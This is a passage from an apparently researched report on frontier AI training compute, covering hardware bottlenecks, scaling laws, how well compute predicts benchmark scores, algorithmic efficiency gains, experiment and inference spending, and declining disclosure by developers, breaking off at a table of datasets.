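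The calculation leaves out growing budgets, which give developers another reason to wait. Including spending growth of 2.4× a year would shorten the best run to about five months. Epoch AI thinks this effect is limited because developers can add new chips to a run that has already started.

Since 2020, training runs for frontier language models have become 1.4× longer each year. (The 1.53× in the decomposition covers a longer period and more models.) At that rate, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up for this by expanding their clusters faster or by spreading a run across several data centers.

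### The limits in late 2026

Chips now appear to be a tighter constraint than power, the reverse of what Epoch AI expected in 2024. An AI chip combines logic circuits, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that connects the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025 and memory since then. All three major memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines.

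AI chip designers cannot quickly end a shortage of high-bandwidth memory by spending more. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They can get more logic by outbidding phone and computer makers, but they already buy almost all of the memory, so increasing its supply requires new factories.

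The largest data centers are still big enough to continue the trend. If training compute grows 5× a year from Grok 4, a training run on trend in November 2026 would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents and could perform that much computation in about 12 weeks at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision.

Data centers are growing more slowly than training compute. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Because training runs also get 1.4× longer each year, training compute at one site can grow 4.6× a year. Once runs stop getting longer, a developer that trains at one site could increase its compute by only about 3.3× a year, unless it also uses less precise arithmetic or raises utilization. The limit on run length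 could therefore slow growth quite soon, though it wouldn't stop it.

Using figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute should slow because each tenfold increase adds about a year between planning a project and seeing its returns, and investors would want to see results before paying for the next step. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data center one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. At the time, OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2× a year. Spending had not slowed by November 2026, when OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. The argument may still prove correct at a larger scale, because only the biggest projects require new factories.

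Leading developers have also increased their compute faster than the world's chip supply has grown, by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so that share can grow at most three- to fivefold. They also have to divide their chips between training and serving paying customers. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that demand for running models is growing much faster than the capacity to run them.

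Growth could also change for reasons that have little to do with hardware. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible causes of a break in the trend, along with the automation of AI research, which could speed up growth.

If growth slowed, regulators would have more time before the compute used in the largest training runs grew tenfold. That currently takes 17 months. It would take 22 months if runs stopped getting longer, and 30 if training compute grew only as fast as the computing power of newly sold AI chips, which is currently growing 2.5× a year.

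## How well compute predicts capability

Training compute predicts a language model's loss very well as long as the developer keeps the same design and data. It predicts benchmark scores across developers much more loosely, because some developers can train far more capable models than others with the same compute, and most can train more capable ones with it each year. Regulators care most about dangerous abilities, and the claim that compute predicts those is mainly inferred from the evidence about loss and benchmark scores.

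### Loss within one family of models

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it, and the model's loss is the average over a large body of text. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14%.

The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

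L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and the three terms add up to the loss:

- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can predict every next word, however much they know.
- A / N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which limits how well the model can represent the patterns in text.
- B / D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

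The exponents α and β determine how quickly the extra loss shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of the dots in one of the original charts, and the published formula did not fit them. The original software had stopped searching for the best constants too early, and the paper had rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to bias the predictions. The corrected formula is

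L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, used about the same training compute but divided it differently between parameters and tokens. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team built to test their results, has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher and was trained on almost five times as many tokens. The last row of the table is for a version of Chinchilla with ten times as much compute, with parameters and tokens increased by the same factor.

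| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from N | Extra loss from D | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Chinchilla with 10× compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

Gopher wasted compute because it was too large for its data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher. So compute predicts loss only if the developer divides it sensibly between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended doubling the data whenever the model doubles in size. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data.

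Chinchilla was a real test of the method. In one of their three analyses, the researchers compared models of different sizes at fixed compute budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Training Chinchilla took almost 200 times the largest of those budgets, and it beat Gopher as they had predicted.

Later work has mostly confirmed that loss falls smoothly with compute. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that, with well-tuned settings, the best achievable loss is fairly consistent with a power law that levels off toward a floor, although the curve bends slightly. The constants carry over less well. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann's team recommended 40 billion parameters for one dataset and 73 billion for another, though some of this gap is an error because the lower figure comes from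 the faulty fit. *Do Quantum Models Scale Like LLMs?* (2026) applies the formula beyond ordinary text, to a model of quantum systems, but with constants that change with the system's physical properties.

The formula also doesn't predict what a model can do, such as whether it can write a working program. In the example, it predicts that ten times as much compute removes a third of the extra loss but lowers total loss by less than 3%, which raises the probability the model typically gives the right token from 13.9% to 14.6%.

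### Benchmark scores across developers

Training compute predicts a model's average score across many tasks much better than its scores on individual tasks. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI used models from eleven architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, to predict the scores of models with ten times as much compute. His predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks, which is still better than guessing.

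Scores on newer tests also clearly rise with training compute. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than random guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, the increase was about 17 points, though scores varied much more around the trend. On both tests, newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute. The comparison leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because outsiders don't know their training compute well enough.

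A single benchmark becomes uninformative once most models score near the top, so Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table compares Epoch AI's ECI scores from September 2026 with compute estimates, for models whose compute was not estimated from test scores.

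| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 116 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 123 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 125 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 140 |
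| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 5 × 10^24 | 141 |

Within the Llama 3 family, the score rises steadily, by about 7 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Across developers, the relation is much weaker. Qwen2.5 72B matched Llama 3.1 405B with about a fifth of the compute, and DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as Grok 3 with less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute. These ten models are not a representative sample. Most of the scores have a margin of error of a few points, which is far too small to explain such differences.

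### Scale and developer know-how

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from the effect of skill. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and fitted

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

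where s is the score after correcting for lucky guesses and C is the training compute. The period term captures improvements that the whole field shares, the developer term captures how much better one company is than others, and the model term is whatever remains.

A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer, s / (1 − s), by e^0.79, or 2.2. A model that scored 30% would then score about 49%.

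Compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores among all 809 models. The developer explains 14% and the release period about 7%, which leaves 47% to differences between individual models. Among the ten major developers, compute explains 45%. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match a model at the 90th percentile. If the less efficient model scored 50%, the more efficient one would score about 78% with the same compute.

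The results are quite different at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale explains 80% to 90% of performance. They compared the best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and the developer +0.3, while the model term subtracted 1.3.

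This is good evidence that scale mattered most, but the exact share is doubtful. The calculation puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model. Estimates for large proprietary models in this dataset come from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and the researchers acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain. If GPT-4.5 took a tenth as much compute, compute's contribution would fall to about 2.1 and the unexplained loss of 1.3 would shrink to 0.5. Compute would still be the largest factor. It also remained the main factor when the researchers left out every model with a LifeArchitect.ai estimate.

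Another reason to be cautious about extrapolating is that extra compute seems to have helped less at higher levels of compute. Among major developers' models with below-median compute, a tenfold increase in compute tripled the odds of a correct answer, but it multiplied the odds by only 1.6 among those above the median. Each group has just 61 models, but the difference matters because regulators mostly care about the larger models.

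### Compute figures that come from test scores

Benchmark imputation estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores by assuming that models with more compute score higher. The resulting figures cannot be evidence for that assumption, and including them would make the relation between compute and capability look stronger than it is. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of its database's documentation, says that any analysis of compute and benchmarks should exclude these figures, which the database labels so that researchers can filter them out.

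For example, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute from its test scores. The estimate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, equals the known figure for Llama 3.1 405B, and the two models' ECI scores are 128.8 and 129.0. A chart of these figures would seem to strongly confirm that equal compute gives equal capability, but estimating compute from test scores makes that result almost inevitable. If OpenAI's methods were three times as efficient as Meta's, GPT-4o would have needed only a third of that compute, and the chart would not show the difference.

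Excluding the imputed figures removes this circularity but makes the sample less representative. According to a reply under the post that introduced the ECI, compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Most of the remaining data come from companies that publish their models' weights, so the relation is best established for models that are usually some way behind the frontier. Estimates from other sources, such as LifeArchitect.ai, could reintroduce the circularity if their makers used a model's performance to guess its size.

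### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

Newer models tend to beat older ones trained with the same compute because developers find better designs, training methods and data. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method gives the same result with half the compute, it doubles a developer's "effective compute", which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

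Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the standard estimate. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same passages of Wikipedia and newspaper text. They then modified Hoffmann's formula so that a parameter or a token counts for more each year:

N_eff = N × e^(a × t) and D_eff = D × e^(b × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are rates that the researchers fit to the data. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the two gains multiply. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

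Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. This is the source of the common figure of about 3× a year for pre-training efficiency gains. The preprint gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or 1.8× to 5.3× a year. The published version kept the eight-month estimate but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. The data therefore show that efficiency has improved but leave the rate very uncertain.

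They also estimated that, between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Doubling every six months for nine years gives only about a 260,000-fold increase, but even then compute contributes more than half of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. They warn that no comparison in their data shows an algorithmic gain of even 10,000-fold.

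Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find that gain experimentally. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each helped, and could account for less than 10×. Innovations they did not test might add another factor of less than 10, for a total below 100×.

Much of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, describes the experiments that compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design for processing text. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, although this extrapolates across at least six orders of magnitude. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in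 AI*, a summary of the research, suggests that apparent algorithmic progress may be the result of more compute. If so, compute matters more to capability than the 3× figure implies, because many of the gains are available only to developers who can train at large scale.

The other likely explanation is better data. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make the newer model's methods a million times as efficient. Their designs don't look different enough for that. But developers now filter their data heavily and often train small models on the output of larger ones (distillation). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Copying a capability through distillation takes much less compute than reaching it first, and the small model's compute figure doesn't include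 the compute used to train the larger one.

Estimates that include such methods are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was 60×. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives a much lower rate, about 1.6× a year, with model size and data held fixed. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

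GPT-4 shows how much the choice matters. If it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years the cost is

C(t) = 2.1 × 10^25 / g^t

| Yearly rate g | Compute to match GPT-4 in March 2026 (FLOP) | Time for a tenfold fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6× | 5 × 10^24 | 4.9 years |
| 3× | 8 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 2 × 10^22 | 1 year |
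| 60× | 1 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The last row is not credible, because it would mean matching GPT-4 with less compute than BERT-Large took in 2018. The compute needed to reach GPT-4's level therefore cannot have fallen by 60× a year for three years.

The compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen at different rates depending on which models are compared. Qwen2.5 72B beat GPT-4's ECI score 18 months later with 2.7 times less compute, a reduction of 1.9× a year. DeepSeek-V2 came within 2 points of GPT-4 after 14 months with 21 times less, or 14× a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3. It was released in August 2025 and scores 11 points above GPT-4, which implies a reduction of at least 6× a year. A rate of 3× a year is reasonable for pre-training alone, but it is probably too low for the total compute needed to match what a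 leading model could do a few years ago.

All these estimates have deeper problems. Ho's 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Estimates can also agree without measuring the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of 3× to 4× a year, but one comes from tests on text, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and one comes from the falling price of using models. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to using 7.5 times more compute, or about 3.5× a year. But in their regression, the whole gain came between the first and second periods and none between the second and third, so it looks more like a single jump than a steady rate.

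### Faster progress since reasoning models

The best ECI score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI fitted the newer trend to models released up to June 2026, and it has held since. The trend line gives 165.8 for mid-September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

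Training compute could explain most of the earlier rate. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 7 points, as in the Llama 3 family, growth of 5× a year would add about 5 points a year. That leaves surprisingly little for algorithmic progress, which at 3× a year should have added more than 3 points. Compute may have less effect at the frontier than in the Llama 3 family, which would fit the weaker effect that Mertens and colleagues found among larger models.

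Growth in training compute cannot explain the newer rate of 14 points a year. At 7 points per tenfold increase, compute would have to grow about 100-fold a year, far more than the known figures show. Grok 4 scored 8 points higher than Grok 3 with only about 9% more compute, and GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with less compute.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. It could not isolate the cause because, within a few months, developers began doing more reinforcement learning and models began writing out their reasoning and using more compute to answer each question. The date is also uncertain, since an earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the change in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

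Compute might still explain the faster progress if it includes reinforcement learning and longer answers, which both use a lot of it, but too few figures are public to test this. The acceleration may also be narrower than the ECI suggests. It shows up mainly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning therefore works well. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts at unusual programming tasks, although WeirdML has little data from before reasoning models.

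### Dangerous abilities

A direct test of whether compute predicts dangerous abilities would need many models with known compute and comparable results on tasks such as planning a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. The models most likely to have such abilities are the leading closed ones, whose compute is usually secret. The argument that compute predicts dangerous abilities therefore relies mostly on evidence about general capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, says pre-training compute was a reasonable proxy for capabilities when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training then made up 90% to 99% of all training compute. The paper says the proxy has been "steadily breaking down" since. This judgment is about capabilities in general, so it is only indirect evidence about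 dangerous ones.

GPQA Diamond is probably the closest of the benchmarks above to a test of dangerous knowledge, because its questions cover advanced biology and chemistry. Scores on it rise with compute, but a good score doesn't establish that a model can guide a person through months of laboratory work, because that is much harder than choosing the right answer from a list.

Compute probably predicts dangerous abilities less well than average scores, because dangerous abilities are specific skills. Owen's prediction errors were three times as large for single tasks as for the average of many. Mertens and colleagues similarly found that the efficiency gap between a developer's own models was 41-fold for general knowledge and 186-fold for mathematics, possibly because some developers had trained specially for mathematics. A developer that trained a model mainly for hacking could presumably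 also make it much better at hacking than its compute would predict.

Some abilities may also appear suddenly. A forecaster who had seen only models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would have concluded from their GPQA Diamond scores that compute made almost no difference to performance.

Even if compute predicted a dangerous ability perfectly today, the relationship would soon be out of date. Suppose the ability first appears in a model trained with Grok 4's compute, 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to reach that ability falls threefold each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could have it about three and a half years later. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, it would take 20 months.

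## What a final training run leaves out

The compute used in a model's final training run is a less complete measure of AI development than it was in 2018. Developers now get large gains from fairly small amounts of post-training and from letting models reason for longer. Most of their research compute goes to experiments, which aren't counted in the final run. The companies with the most compute also publish too little for outsiders to estimate the size of their largest runs. In September 2026, the largest known run was still Grok 4's, from July 2025. By then, Epoch AI had started to estimate how many chips leading developers use as well as how much compute goes into their models.

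### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperformed it on many tasks, including coding. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute but could not yet use it at full scale.

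OpenAI has published neither figure. From satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and a third-party estimate, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The geometric means of those ranges are about 63,000 chips and 122 days. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, that gives 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about half of Grok 4's compute. This is about a fifteenth of the 4 × 10^27 FLOP figure that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5, which is another reason to doubt their exact split between scale and skill.

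Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and that a developer could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate based on limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

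Post-training could improve models with little additional compute because it started so small. When it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, tripling it raises the total by only about 2%.

This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a very large model requires many slow, expensive experiments, as well as high-quality training tasks that take months to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, although Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

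Epoch AI predicted that the saving would not last. By one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. Tripling post-training from there would double the compute of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of data or training tasks prevented this.

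OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but public evidence does not show whether the prediction was correct. GPT-6 could have taken more compute than GPT-4.5 but less than Grok 4, or more than both.

Even before GPT-5, the largest models were no longer reliably the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while growth of 5× a year would have allowed 56 times as much. The models that kept up with the trend, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than smaller competitors. Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote CSET's 2022 forecast, made a similar point about xAI in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer. In his view, xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result with money because better algorithms are hard to find.

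### Experiments

Before the final training run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates training data, and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimated how much of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute went to final runs in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) extends this analysis to two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

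| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Final runs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted the estimated FLOP of each released model to dollars, assuming $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training. They matched each spending period with the models released a quarter later, since developers pay for compute before release.

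The OpenAI figure is based on documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the final runs' share falls from 9.6% to 6.9%.

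MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, close to the other two. The 12.2% is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not remove the experiments behind Hailuo from MiniMax's total.

The shares are also based on spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. If experiments ran at half the utilization of final runs, the final runs that made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending would make up about 18% of its computing operations.

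Two smaller companies disclosed their costs for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard of what AI developers publish. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer, which builds models for businesses, reported about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for R&D. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) interprets this as about 80% for the final run. On that reading, Writer spent most of its budget on the final run, which no company in the table above did.

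The gap between the cost of a final run and the total cost may not be new. Carey estimated in 2018 that AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million including experiments, and Cottier and colleagues later estimated that the final run cost $600,000, or 6% of that. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different methods, but experiments probably took most of the compute in 2018 too, at least for some projects. The totals have since grown to billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller.

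The cost of experiments also affects how long a leading developer can stay ahead. A competitor that learns which ideas worked can skip much of the search and repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. If so, we would expect companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's spending fits this prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly say that three companies are too few to settle the question.

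### Training data from other models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models generated. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. It is unclear whether a model's training compute should include the compute that produced such data.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B wrote 2 trillion of them. There are at least three defensible totals:

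| What the total includes | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| The new model's training run | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| That run and writing the 2 trillion tokens | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Both, and training Llama 3.1 405B | 4.1 × 10^25 |

The totals differ by a factor of 34, and only the last is above 10^25. The developer may not be able to calculate the last total, because a company that buys data from a closed model doesn't know how much compute went into that model. The first total is the easiest to check, but it makes a small model trained on a large model's output look like one from an ordinary small run.

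### Inference

A model's abilities can vary even after training ends and its training compute is fixed. A reasoning model can solve harder problems when it has more time to work on them, so a single training compute figure corresponds to a range of abilities.

The compute needed to run models has grown as their answers have become longer. Training the 100-billion-parameter example model from the first section took as much compute as generating 30 billion answers of 1,000 tokens. If the model writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, one billion answers use the same amount. A popular product could generate that many answers in days.

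OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, a bit over a quarter of its compute budget. By 2025, inference took about half, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Final training runs made up about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If they remained at about 10% of R&D compute spending, their share of the total fell to about 5% in 2025.

Counting operations does not work very well for inference either. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined chip sales with an index of how well chips run AI agents. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6×. Tracking only operations would have missed more than a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

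### What developers still publish

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 items of information, nine of them about compute. Those nine include the amount of compute used in the final run, the total including R&D, the length of the run, the hardware and the energy used.

| Compute items disclosed | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | IBM, Writer |
| 44% | DeepSeek |
| 22% | AI21 Labs, Meta |
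| 11% | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
| 0% | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

The average score is 26%. A developer that scores 11% discloses one item, almost certainly the name of its compute supplier, which nine of the 13 developers disclose. Only IBM and Writer state how much compute their final runs used. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers of the models thought to use the most compute disclose the least about it.

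Non-disclosure matters less for models with public weights. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta publish the size of their training data, and anyone can count the parameters of a model they can download, so the 6ND formula still works. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither number, so the formula can't be applied to their models.

The average score across all 100 items in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of this drop comes from stricter scoring, since only nine items stayed the same between the two editions. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its model in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 late, as Stanford HAI notes. The share of companies that agreed to fill in a report for the index fell from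 74% to 30%, according to the 2025 edition.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies keep quiet because they see compute as a competitive advantage. This is plausible and would explain why IBM and Writer, whose models cost $10 million or less, are willing to be open.

Anthropic has since proposed that leading developers report how they allocate their compute, among other things. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's own figures and a plan to let outside evaluators check them. Such reports would help show how much compute goes to experiments, but knowing how a company divides its compute is not enough to work out how many FLOP went into a particular model.

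### Slowdown or secrecy

If training compute had kept growing 5× a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Growth of 4× or 6× a year would give 3.6 × 10^27 or 6.3 × 10^27. Yet in September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. Either developers stopped scaling up their runs, or they stopped disclosing how much compute they used.

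Growth in training compute probably slowed in 2025. GPT-5 showed that a developer could make progress without a larger run, and chips were scarce. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000, probably more. Using about half of the company's chips for three months would have left too few for customers and experiments. He did not expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027.

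The shortage is a weaker explanation for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s by the end of 2025. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, a quarter of them could perform 10^27 FLOP in about ten weeks. Reaching 5 × 10^27 would have been much harder, requiring half of the chips, or roughly all of OpenAI's R&D compute, for five and a half months.

Secrecy alone could also explain the lack of a known new record. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions in a footnote that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Outsiders cannot count operations without knowing the number of parameters and training tokens, and imputing compute from benchmark scores does not work for reasoning models. xAI holds the known record partly because it and Elon Musk said more about its training runs than other developers did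 about theirs.

Most likely, at least one developer has trained a model with more compute than Grok 4 without saying so publicly, but the largest run is still below the old trend line. The available evidence cannot confirm either guess. Epoch AI's rate of 5× a year is therefore best read as a measurement up to mid-2025 and as an extrapolation when applied to late 2026.

### Counting chips and companies

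Developers can keep the details of a training run secret more easily than they can hide a data center or billions of dollars in chip purchases. Epoch AI now maintains several datasets on data centers and chip purchases.

| Dataset | What it measures | Evidence and coverage |
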